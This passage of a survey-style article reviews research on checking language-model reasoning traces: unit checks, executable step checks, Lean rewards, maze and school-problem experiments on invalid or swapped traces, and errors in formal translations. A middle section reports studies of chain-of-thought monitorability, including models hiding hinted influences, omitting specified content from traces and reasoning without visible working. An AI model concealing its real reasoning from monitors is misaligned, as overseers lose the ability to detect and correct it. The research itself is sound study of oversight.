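The check can also reject good reasoning. One problem asks how much Joseph spent in total if he spent $500 in May and $60 less in June. The program correctly answered $940, but it had labelled the 60 as a count, so the subtraction mixed units. Perrier presents the answer as right by luck, reached through an invalid operation. That seems too harsh, because the 60 is in dollars and only the label was wrong.

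Perrier tested a relaxed and a strict version of the check on 199 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The strict version requires at least 80% of operations to have suitable inputs and at least 80% to have consistent units. It accepted 514 programs, of which 471 (91.6%) gave the right answer and 43 gave a wrong one. Of the programs it rejected, 42.4% gave the right answer.

The system takes a vote among the accepted programs and gives no answer if none are accepted. The relaxed version answered 140 questions and, judging by the reported percentages, got 139 right. The strict version answered 112 and got 108 right, so the stricter check mainly reduced the number of questions answered.

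Perrier's headline comparison is less useful because its baseline is so low. The relaxed version reached 69.8% accuracy, against 19.6% for GPT-5 when asked only for answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 85.4% on GSM8K in Liu and colleagues' tests by writing out its reasoning once. Perrier mentions that GPT-5's outputs were often cut off, which might explain both the low baseline and why so many programs failed the check.

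### Running the calculations and auditing the rest

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) checks what it can by machine and leaves the rest to a model. One model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. Another then translates the trace into a small formal language with four kinds of step. ASSUME takes an item from the list, COMPUTE contains an executable calculation, DEDUCE draws an inference from named premises, and CONCLUDE gives the answer.

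Hiding the trace from the first model makes it harder for that model to invent premises that excuse a mistake. However, the second model is prompted to add any other assumptions the trace relies on, so it can still introduce such a premise.

Suppose a robot at position (3, 4) faces west and must never enter (2, 3). The trace moves it forward to (2, 4). A DEDUCE step claims that moving west lowers the first coordinate by one, and a model judges whether this follows. A COMPUTE step then contains the expression

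position = [position[0] − 1, position[1]]

and the claimed result, [2, 4]. The checker runs the expression, gets the same result, and confirms that the new position is not [2, 3].

| Check | Who does it | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Program | A step relies on a claim that the trace has not yet established |
| Calculation | Program, where the expression can run | The stated result is wrong |
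| Constraints | Program if there is a formula, otherwise a model | The robot enters a forbidden cell |
| Assumptions and deductions | Model | A claim does not follow from the premises it cites |
| Conclusion | Model | The answer does not follow from the earlier claims |

All of these checks might miss the raspberry mistake. Running 120 − 67 gives 53, as claimed, and the final audit assumes that all earlier claims are valid. VeryTrace would catch the error only if the trace justified the subtraction in a DEDUCE step, or if some constraint ruled out the result.

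When a check fails, the original model gets a report identifying the faulty step, then tries again, up to five times. According to the published algorithm, the fifth revision becomes the answer without another check.

With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking in every role, accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, a gain of two problems. On 300 robot-planning tasks, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 89.3%, while a simpler method, in which the model generates its own verification questions, reached 70.0%. On CLUTRR, a test of working out how people in a story are related, both methods reached about 70%, up from 36%.

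These results suggest that running code helps most when a trace has many exact steps. In the AIME problems, 81% of the calculation checks were mechanical, compared with 3% in CLUTRR. Zhong and colleagues replaced all mechanical checks of calculations and constraints with a model's judgement. Success fell from 91% to 84% on medium-sized planning tasks and from 82% to 77% on large ones, but rose by one percentage point on small ones. As a stand-alone checker of GSM8K solutions, VeryTrace had a false accept rate of 9.7% and a false reject rate of 11.4%.

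### Rewarding single proof steps

A model that writes its proofs in Lean needs no translation, and Lean can report an error at each tactic. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use these reports as training rewards. The model attempts each theorem four times. A complete proof earns a reward of 1, a failed one earns 0, and each tactic also gets its own reward:

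- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

Training then subtracts from each value the fraction of the four attempts that succeeded. If one attempt succeeded, the three values become 0.75, −0.30 and −0.35. Training therefore still penalizes a valid tactic in a failed proof, only slightly less than a faulty one.

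The last rule treats everything after the first error as invalid reasoning, because the model wrote it as a continuation of a broken proof. This is harsher than necessary when a theorem has two separate parts and the model gets only the first wrong, since its correct proof of the second part also gets the larger penalty. Still, dropping the rule lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The rule would suit an exploratory trace badly. In the binary-digits example from the first section, it would treat everything after the false answer of 20 as invalid, including the correction.

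Kim and Yun tested two provers on two benchmarks, with 32 and 64 attempts per problem. STP-Lean achieved the highest solve rate, on miniF2F with 64 attempts. It solved 56.7% of the problems before training, 57.9% after training on whole-proof rewards alone, and 59.2% after training with tactic rewards as well. Across the eight comparisons, adding tactic rewards to whole-proof rewards raised the solve rate by 0 to 1.4 percentage points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated tests.

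The rewards don't measure whether a valid step is useful. In one failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model wrote out nine special cases of an equation and then called a tactic that handles only linear arithmetic with whole numbers. The call failed and got the larger penalty. The nine special cases, which were valid but useless, got the smaller one.

More detailed rewards do not always help. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried one reward based on how powerful each tactic was and another based on how the tactic changed the number of open goals. Both did slightly worse than a reward based only on success or failure.

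### Coverage, guarantees and cost

| Method | Coverage | What approval guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Proved statements for 57% of steps in FormalStep | The Lean statement is true, but the overall score is an estimate | About seven proof attempts per step |
| Typed Chain-of-Thought | School arithmetic, with a strictly approved program for 56% of questions | Most quantities fit together, though the operations may be the wrong ones | Several programs per question, then a cheap check |
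| VeryTrace | Any subject, but with few mechanical checks outside mathematics and planning | The calculations that ran are correct, and a model found no fault with the rest | Model calls that increase with the number of steps, for up to five rounds |
| Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning | Every tactic, but only in proofs written in Lean | Lean accepts the whole proof | Almost nothing beyond ordinary training with Lean |

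Running the code is enough to check a single calculation when the formula is not in doubt. A Lean proof is worth the extra effort when a step makes a general claim, such as one about all values of x. Typed Chain-of-Thought is best treated as a quick check for mixed-up units.

LeanPRM avoids most of the burden by using Lean only to prepare training data. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model on 10,264 proofs whose steps Lean had helped to label. On 200 other proofs labelled the same way, the share in which the model judged every step correctly rose from 48.2% to 74.7%. Training on human labels instead gave 60.3%, but produced better results on ProcessBench, a benchmark labelled by people. The trained model can check proofs in ordinary language without Lean, but its verdicts lack the guarantee that a Lean proof provides.

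## Valid traces, correct answers and faithful reports

The checkers in the last two sections test validity, which is whether the steps of a trace follow from its premises. People who read a trace usually also want to know about two separate properties, correctness (whether the answer is right) and faithfulness (whether the model reached the answer in the way the trace describes).

Suppose someone asks a model to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The numbers form ten pairs (1 and 20, 2 and 19, and so on) that each add up to 21, so the sum is 210. The four cases below are invented, so we can stipulate what the model computed.

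| What the model computes | What it writes | Valid | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It copies 210 from an answer key left in the prompt | Ten pairs of 21 make 210 | Yes | Yes | No |
| It multiplies 20 by 20 and halves the result | The same calculation, giving 200 | No | No | Yes |
| It counts 11 pairs, then works out 11 × 21 as 210 | The same calculation, giving 210 | No | Yes | Yes |
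| It misreads 20 as 12 and adds up six pairs of 13 | The same calculation, giving 78 | Yes | No | Yes |

The first trace is a valid derivation, but the model did not use it to produce the answer. If the key had been wrong, the model would have copied the wrong number. The second trace accurately reports a mistaken calculation. Together, the four cases show that none of the three properties implies another, and that even two of them do not guarantee the third.

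If a trace is sound, its final answer is correct. The fourth trace is valid but unsound because the model started from a false premise. VeriCoT has approved traces with wrong answers, so passing a check in practice doesn't guarantee a correct answer either.

Nwadike and colleagues recommend that researchers evaluate traces for validity and faithfulness instead of only counting correct answers, because a model can answer from memory or from associations between words. One of their examples is a test question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that has seen the definition can answer "appeal to ignorance" without reasoning, and a person who has never seen the term could not deduce it. A model may also solve problems that seem to need reasoning without doing any. If it has seen three school word problems, it may have to reason through the fourth,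 but if it has seen 10,000, it may complete the next by repeating a learned pattern.

Nwadike and colleagues use "reasoning" only for a kind of search in which the results so far determine both the next step and when to stop. A model that recalls a correct answer and then writes out a derivation has not done this kind of search, even if its trace is valid.

### Replaying a search through a maze

Ordinary traces are hard to check even for validity, because their sentences have no exact meaning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to write traces in which every line records one operation of a known search algorithm. The models must find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells, each either free or a wall.

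The algorithm, A* (pronounced "A star"), keeps a list of open cells, which it has found but not yet explored, and a list of closed cells, which it has explored. For each open cell, it adds the number of moves needed to get there from the start to an estimate of the moves left, which is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It closes the open cell with the lowest total, opens that cell's free neighbours, and repeats this until it closes the goal. It can then read off the path.

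Suppose the start is at (1, 1), the goal is at (3, 2), and there are no walls nearby. After A* has closed the start, the trace might continue like this:

```
create 2 1 c1 c2
create 1 2 c1 c2
close 2 1 c1 c2
```

The first line records that A* has opened cell (2, 1), which is one move from the start and an estimated two moves from the goal.

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a validator that replays such a trace against the maze, keeping its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejects the trace if a line is malformed, opens a wall or a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't open. In the example, "close 3 1" would fail as the third line because no earlier line had opened that cell. The trace must also close the goal by the end, and the path in the model's answer must be the one the trace leads to. The validator does not check that the search always chose the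 most promising cell, so a valid trace is a legal search but may not be the one A* would have made.

The two models, with about 380 million parameters each, were trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes apiece, with correct traces and paths. One model's mazes had no loops, and the other's had randomly scattered walls. Each model was then tested on 1,000 new mazes of the kind it had trained on. The model trained on loop-free mazes found a correct path for 79.9% of them, and 2.3% of those paths came with an invalid trace. The model trained on scattered walls found a correct path for 56.2%, and 18.9% of those paths came with an invalid trace.

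The gap widened on harder mazes. For this test, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 loop-free mazes and measured difficulty by the length of the trace A* produces.

| Length of the A* trace, in tokens | Mazes solved | Correct paths with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 12.1% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 38.3% |
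| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 48.2% |

The last row covers only about 81 correct paths, but the trend is clear.

In 8.2% of the loop-free model's responses and 6.7% of the scattered-wall model's, the trace followed the rules of the search but counted as invalid because the model answered with a different path from the one the trace led to. Valmeekam and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, since the answer evidently did not come from the search in the trace.

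### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the training data so that each maze came with its own correct path but another maze's trace. Models trained on this data wrote traces that looked like A* searches but were never valid. They did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solved after training on correct traces | Solved after training on swapped traces |
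|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Loop-free | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Loop-free | Loop-free with long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Loop-free | Caves with open chambers | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Scattered walls | Caves with open chambers | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The swapped models could not have found 83% of the paths by luck, so they must have used some computation that their traces do not describe. The traces are therefore unfaithful if we read them as searches of the given maze. Writing them still helped, since a model trained without traces on loop-free mazes solved only 10.0%.

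It is unclear why irrelevant traces help. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the swapped share grew, which suggests to them that consistency matters more than meaning. They also speculate that the extra tokens act like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it. Part of the swapped models' lead may simply come from writing fewer malformed traces. The loop-free model trained on correct traces wrote a malformed trace in 36% of its responses across all the tests, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart, and these errors may have kept it from solving some mazes.

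Further training with reinforcement learning improved all these models' answers but did not reliably improve their traces. On its own kind of maze, the loop-free model rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and 97% to 98% of its correct paths had valid traces throughout training. The scattered-wall model rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The newly solved mazes don't explain all of this fall, because the share of all responses with both a correct path and a valid trace also dropped, from about 46% to 39%. The swapped models reached 99.5% and 98.5% without writing a single valid trace. Rewarding outcomes does not favor valid steps if a model can reach correct answers without them.

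In these maze experiments, a long trace, which people often take as a sign that the model found a problem hard, was a better sign that the problem was unfamiliar. The loop-free model's trace lengths had a rank correlation of 0.98 with those of A* on mazes like its training data, but only 0.02 on scattered-wall mazes. In a related experiment, a model trained on loop-free mazes solved only five of 100 trivial problems with no walls between start and goal. In many of the others, it kept writing until it reached its length limit.

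### Four checks on a school problem

The maze results might not carry over to traces that derive an answer, because maze traces record a search rather than an argument. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments on iGSM, a collection of artificial school mathematics problems. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities depend on which. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23 to keep the numbers small.

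One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. The number of salivary glands in each manatee equals the number of manatees in each marsh. The problem also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant. The correct trace has five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
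3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which leaves 16
5. Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14

A program applies four checks to a trace like this.

| Check | A change that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Every name has an earlier definition | Leaving out step 3, so that step 4 uses an undefined Q |
| Each step uses exactly the inputs that the problem prescribes | Writing m = A + w in step 4 |
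| The arithmetic is right | Writing 21 × 16 = 15 in step 5 |
| The last step defines the quantity in the question | Stopping after step 4 |

The second check is stricter than the notion of validity used so far. A and Q are both 21, so "m = A + w" gives the right value for m. A solver would accept the equation because it tests only whether a result follows from the problem, and the problem implies that A and Q are equal. The program tests the reason that the trace gives, and it rejects the equation because a manatee's organs are its glands and ilea, and the number of manatees in the marsh is not one of them.

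Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on correct traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, some harder than those it had trained on.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share of those invalid traces that fail only when compared with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
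| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On the hardest problems, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers had invalid traces. Most of the traces with faulty form did not parse, for instance because they used an undefined symbol. But 384 of the 750 invalid traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic.

In 377 of these 384 traces, a step used the wrong input. The answer was usually still correct for one of two reasons. In 234 traces, the wrong input led to the same value as the right one. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. For example, one trace about cheetahs used the number of cells in the wrong organ but multiplied it by zero.

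Such escapes are probably more common here than in ordinary mathematics, because every value lies between 0 and 22 and zeros spread through the products. The result also depends on how strict the second check is. If we accept steps that used a wrong input but got the right value, the share of correct answers with invalid traces falls from 31.6% to roughly 22%, still far above the 0.5% on problems of the length the model had trained on.

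The program can also be too lenient, because it checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. One problem asks for the number of bones in an enclosure with 2 geckos, 7 crocodiles and 1 lizard. The problem gives each gecko 6 bones, each crocodile 0 and each lizard 8, so the total is 2 × 6 + 7 × 0 + 1 × 8 = 20. The model multiplied the 7 crocodiles by the lizard's 8 bones, and the lizard by the crocodile's 0, which gave 68, or 22 modulo 23. The step used the right six numbers and made no arithmetic mistake, so the trace passed with a wrong answer. On the hardest problems, 109 of the 1,735 traces that passed had wrong answers. Typed Chain-of-Thought, described in the previous section, has a similar limitation, since it cannot tell a sum of two counts from a difference.

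### Training on swapped and scrambled traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces from unrelated problems. It answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, though none of its traces was about the problem it was given. The average is that high because many of the test problems are short. The model solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems it scored about 17%, little better than the 15% it could get by always answering zero.

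A model trained to answer without any trace did slightly better, with 88% in the training range, so irrelevant traces brought no benefit here. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those for the mazes because a harder school problem needs a longer chain of calculations, each of which depends on earlier ones, while an unfamiliar maze has a different layout in a grid of the same size. An irrelevant trace gives the model no place to store the intermediate results.

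Another experiment replaced the opening sentences of each training trace with the same tokens in random order and left the rest intact. At the mildest setting, which scrambled about a fifth of the tokens, the model matched the one trained on clean traces at every level of difficulty, scoring 60.1% against 58.0% on the hardest problems, even though every trace began with gibberish and failed the check. With 29% of the tokens scrambled, the model still solved 75% of the problems with fifteen operations, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace. Heavier scrambling eventually destroyed the benefit. The scrambled blocks still contained names and values, so they may have served as working memory in a form that no reader could follow.

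Earlier researchers took the traces of iGSM models as evidence of planning, because the models computed only the quantities the question required. Puduppully and colleagues showed that this behavior depends heavily on the training data. When a model was trained on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on fifteen-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after the usual training.

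They also changed only the question in existing problems, to ask about a randomly chosen quantity, such as the manatee's salivary glands. The usual model sometimes kept working towards the original question. At twenty operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in problems with more irrelevant sentences from 1.3% to 9.6%. This shows a habit left over from training, which weakens the evidence for planning. It doesn't overturn that evidence, because the model still left out everything unnecessary in at least 90% of cases.

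### From small models to frontier models

All these models were tiny and learned a single task from computer-generated examples. They never learned ordinary language, so the words in their traces could get meaning only from that task. Frontier models, the most capable ones available, learn from vast amounts of human writing before they learn to write long traces. The rates measured in these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often a frontier model's traces are invalid, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly.

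Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary language. They trained versions of it on 50,000 loop-free mazes and wrote the A* traces in English sentences.

| Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Loop-free with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Caves with open chambers | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

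Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with those of the small models. That seems right for the caves, where only 33.7% of the correct paths from the model trained on correct traces had a valid trace. On the two loop-free types, though, every correct path from that model had one. Swapped traces never gave higher accuracy than no traces, and correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points on the mazes with long corridors. These results therefore give little support to the claim that meaning hardly matters, although Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included mazes, which complicates the interpretation.

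The more robust finding is that a correct answer to a problem unlike those in training is weak evidence of a valid trace. It appeared in both studies, even though the models were trained on correct traces and were not rewarded for hiding anything. Checking a frontier model's traces on familiar tasks does not show that its traces are equally reliable on harder ones.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that the traces of large models must contain some of the real computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can perform only so many steps in sequence in a single pass, so it has to carry out long serial reasoning through the text it writes. The swapped model's collapse on long school problems fits this argument. But the scrambled traces show that text can carry a computation without being a valid derivation, or even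 readable.

### Evidence about faithfulness

Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure faithfulness, which requires evidence about what caused the answer. Researchers usually get that evidence by changing the prompt or the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Some ask a question with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a leaked answer or the user's own opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and they can then check whether the trace mentions the hint. Puduppully and colleagues cite several such studies from 2023 to 2025, in which plausible traces left out things that had affected the answer. Other researchers cut a model's trace short or corrupt it, which often leaves the answer unchanged, though how often depends on the task.

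In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) gave models hints and compared ways of detecting when a model relied on a hint without saying so. Success depended less on whether the model reasoned in text or in internal states than on the task and how much access the detector had to the model's internals. One relevant feature of a task is whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning that can support it.

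A proof checker can help with some of these cases. Suppose a mathematics problem comes with a leaked answer that is wrong. No valid derivation leads to that answer from true premises, so a trace that ends with it must contain a mistake for the checker to find. If the leaked answer is right, a capable model can copy it and then write a valid derivation, which the checker will approve. In a subject like tax law, where the model supplies some of the premises, even a wrong answer might have a valid trace.

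Many safety researchers use a more modest standard than faithfulness, called monitorability. A model is monitorable to the extent that an observer can tell when it does something undesirable, such as cheating on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Reading traces worked substantially better than looking at actions and outputs alone in almost every setting. The traces evidently contained real information about the models' behaviour, unlike the swapped traces in the mazes.

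Training can increase the information a trace contains about the model's output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to preserve as much of this information as possible, which made the model's behaviour easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. But a trace could predict the output very well and still misdescribe how the model arrived at it.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

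A trace with no false sentences may still leave out most of the computation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reported in December 2026 that such omissions are becoming easier for these models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

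The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

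A month earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had attributed the same two abilities to different parts of a model's development. Reasoning without a trace improves with some architecture changes and as the base model, the version before any training on tasks, gets better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

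These findings weaken the argument that long reasoning has to appear in the text. It still has to when a problem exceeds what the model can do internally, but that limit is rising. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs its own output through the same layers again before it writes a token. Each loop adds serial steps that do not appear in the text. When a model can solve a problem without a trace, it may settle on the answer first and write the derivation afterwards. The tests measure what models can do without a trace, so they do not show that models usually do this when they write one.

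### Why a checker of text cannot establish faithfulness

A model might be asked twice for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 20, with the answer key in the prompt both times. In the first run it ignores the key and adds up ten pairs. In the second it copies 210 from the key, but writes the same derivation, word for word. A checker that receives the question and the trace gets identical input both times, so it must return the same verdict. It can correctly report that the derivation is valid, but only the first trace is faithful. A stronger solver or a kernel proved correct would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two runs.

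A failed check can sometimes be evidence that a trace is unfaithful. If the trace records a search of the wrong maze but the model still gives a correct path, the model must have found that path some other way. But a failed check doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful either, since the model may have made exactly the mistake that its trace contains, as in the third case in the first table.

Evidence of faithfulness has to come from outside the trace. Researchers can remove an answer key from the prompt and run the model again, alter a step and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal activity. These methods show what tends to influence a model under the conditions tested, but they don't certify an individual trace as Lean certifies a proof.

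How much a trace's faithfulness matters depends on what the trace is for. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is equally good however Claude found it. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend that people in safety-critical fields have a third party verify a model's solutions instead of relying on its traces. This is good advice when a solution can be judged without knowing how the model reached it, but a decision about someone's benefits often can't be. Where the rules leave room for judgement, a grant and a refusal may each have a valid derivation from acceptable premises. If the model decided by the applicant's surname and then wrote a derivation to fit, a checker would approve it, and would also approve the opposite decision for the next applicant with the same circumstances.

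## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A checker cannot determine how a model arrived at its answer or what someone meant by a theorem written in Lean. A formal statement has translation fidelity if it makes the same claim as the ordinary-language statement, about the same objects and under the same conditions. (Many researchers call this faithfulness, which is easily confused with the faithfulness of traces.) The kernel receives only the formal statement and its proof. If two people write the same line of Lean but mean different theorems, the kernel must return the same result for both, although the line matches at most one of the theorems. The kernel confirms that a statement is well formed, but a well-formed statement can still make the wrong claim.

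### Three wrong translations

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. On Xena, Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right. Written slightly differently, it is:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Lean accepts the definition, but the statement is false. Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Any attempt to prove it will fail, but a prover that also looks for refutations should find this counterexample at once. Requiring a and b to be positive repairs the statement, since c must then be positive too.

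*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. A correct translation concludes that there is a point x in the set such that, for every point y in the set, f(y) ≤ f(x).

One wrong version leaves out the condition that the set has at least one point. This version is false because the empty set is compact but has no point where a function could reach a maximum, and a failed proof would expose the error. The English sentence also leaves out the condition, because mathematicians take it for granted, so a word-for-word translation produces the false version.

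Another wrong version reverses the quantifiers: for every y in the set, there is an x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true, because we can choose x = y. Lean will accept a very short proof of it, so the mistake causes no error. The only warning sign is that the proof never uses continuity or compactness.

The third problem is subtraction. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, but subtraction still has to return a natural number, so 3 − 5 is 0. The effect on a translation depends on the claim, as three invented examples show.

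| Claim | With ordinary subtraction | With Lean's natural numbers | Would a failed proof expose the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a − b) + b = a | True | False, since (3 − 5) + 5 = 5 | Yes |
| a − b ≥ 0 | False if b is larger than a | Trivially true | No |
| If a − 5 = 0, then a² ≤ 25 | True, and only about a = 5 | True, but about every a from 0 to 5 | No |

Mohammad and Sheikh measured how many wrong formal statements can be caught by trying to prove them. They made the wrong statements by applying fixed rules to correct ones, such as swapping two quantifiers, and then ran a short automatic proof search on each. Treating every unproved statement as wrong caught 41.2% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. This method caught 62% of missing hypotheses but only 18% of type mistakes, such as using the wrong kind of number. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3% of all the errors.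 (The paper's abstract attributes the 41.2% to type-checking, but its results table lists only 11.4% for type-checking.)

Mohammad and Sheikh's own method caught 89.6%. A model lists claims that should follow from the original theorem and claims that should not, and Lean tests which of them follow from the translation. The method has a weakness in principle. Any two theorems are provably equivalent, because Lean can prove each one from the other by ignoring the premise. Mohammad and Sheikh define a good translation by provable equivalence, so the reversed extreme value theorem would count as good. Their test can tell it from the correct version only when the prover exceeds its limit of 30 seconds per query.

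The test also accepted a translation of "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" that replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. The monoid version is false, although Mohammad and Sheikh describe the replacement as a change of convention that no proof can detect. For example, the map that sends a pair of natural numbers to their sum has a trivial kernel, because only (0, 0) has sum 0, but it is not injective, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have sum 1.

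### How often a statement compiles but is wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on translating 227 statements, without proofs, into Lean. The statements came from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. A theorem can have several correct translations, so there was no answer key. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the fidelity of each translation that compiled, from 0 to 10, and a translation was accepted if both gave it at least 9.

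The strongest of the eight was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library, request drafts from a specialised model and read the compiler's error messages. It produced 198 statements that compiled (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). That gap of 29.5 percentage points was the largest of the eight. Gemini-2.5-Pro, working without tools, had the smallest gap, 1.3 points, but only because most of its statements did not compile.

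Three reviewers, without seeing the judges' verdicts, examined all 67 of the agent's statements that compiled but were rejected by the judges. By majority they found 54 wrong and 13 correct, so real errors account for at least 23.8 of the 29.5 points. An expert examined 70 accepted statements and confirmed 67, so the judges' acceptances are more reliable than their rejections. On a random sample from another system, Harmonic's Aristotle, the judges agreed with the majority of reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. Pairs of reviewers disagreed on 9% to 24% of this sample, so no judge could have matched all of them.

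The compiler's error messages helped the agent most but also caused most of its errors. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected nine of them. With the error messages alone, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. An agent that keeps changing a statement until it compiles may end up with one that means something different. Of the statements written with this feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of those finished within two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Some of that drop probably reflects harder theorems.

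One rejected statement differed only slightly from what was meant. In the textbook, a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, with the unstated assumption that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib assigns every square matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions without containing the identity, so the formal statement is false. The three reviewers scored the formal statement 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

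Newer models do much better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted 83.3% from each. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections and classified only four as translation errors. This evidence is weaker than the human review, since Opus was partly assessing its own work. The textbooks are public, so both translators may also have seen them in training.

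Still, we should expect a judge's rejections to become less reliable as translators improve. Let e be the fraction of compiled statements that are wrong, m the fraction of wrong statements that the judge accepts, and f the fraction of correct ones that it rejects. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong statements and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of all statements are wrong, 79% of the ones it rejects are actually wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. The error rates of the two newer models are unknown because nobody reviewed the statements the judge accepted.

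### Harder mathematics and subtler errors

Undergraduate theorems mostly use concepts that Mathlib already defines, but a theorem in a graduate textbook may depend on a long chain of definitions that nobody has formalized. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. The best systems correctly translated 9.8% of statements and 16.7% of definitions. On about 700 items with the longest chains, the best result was 2.6%.

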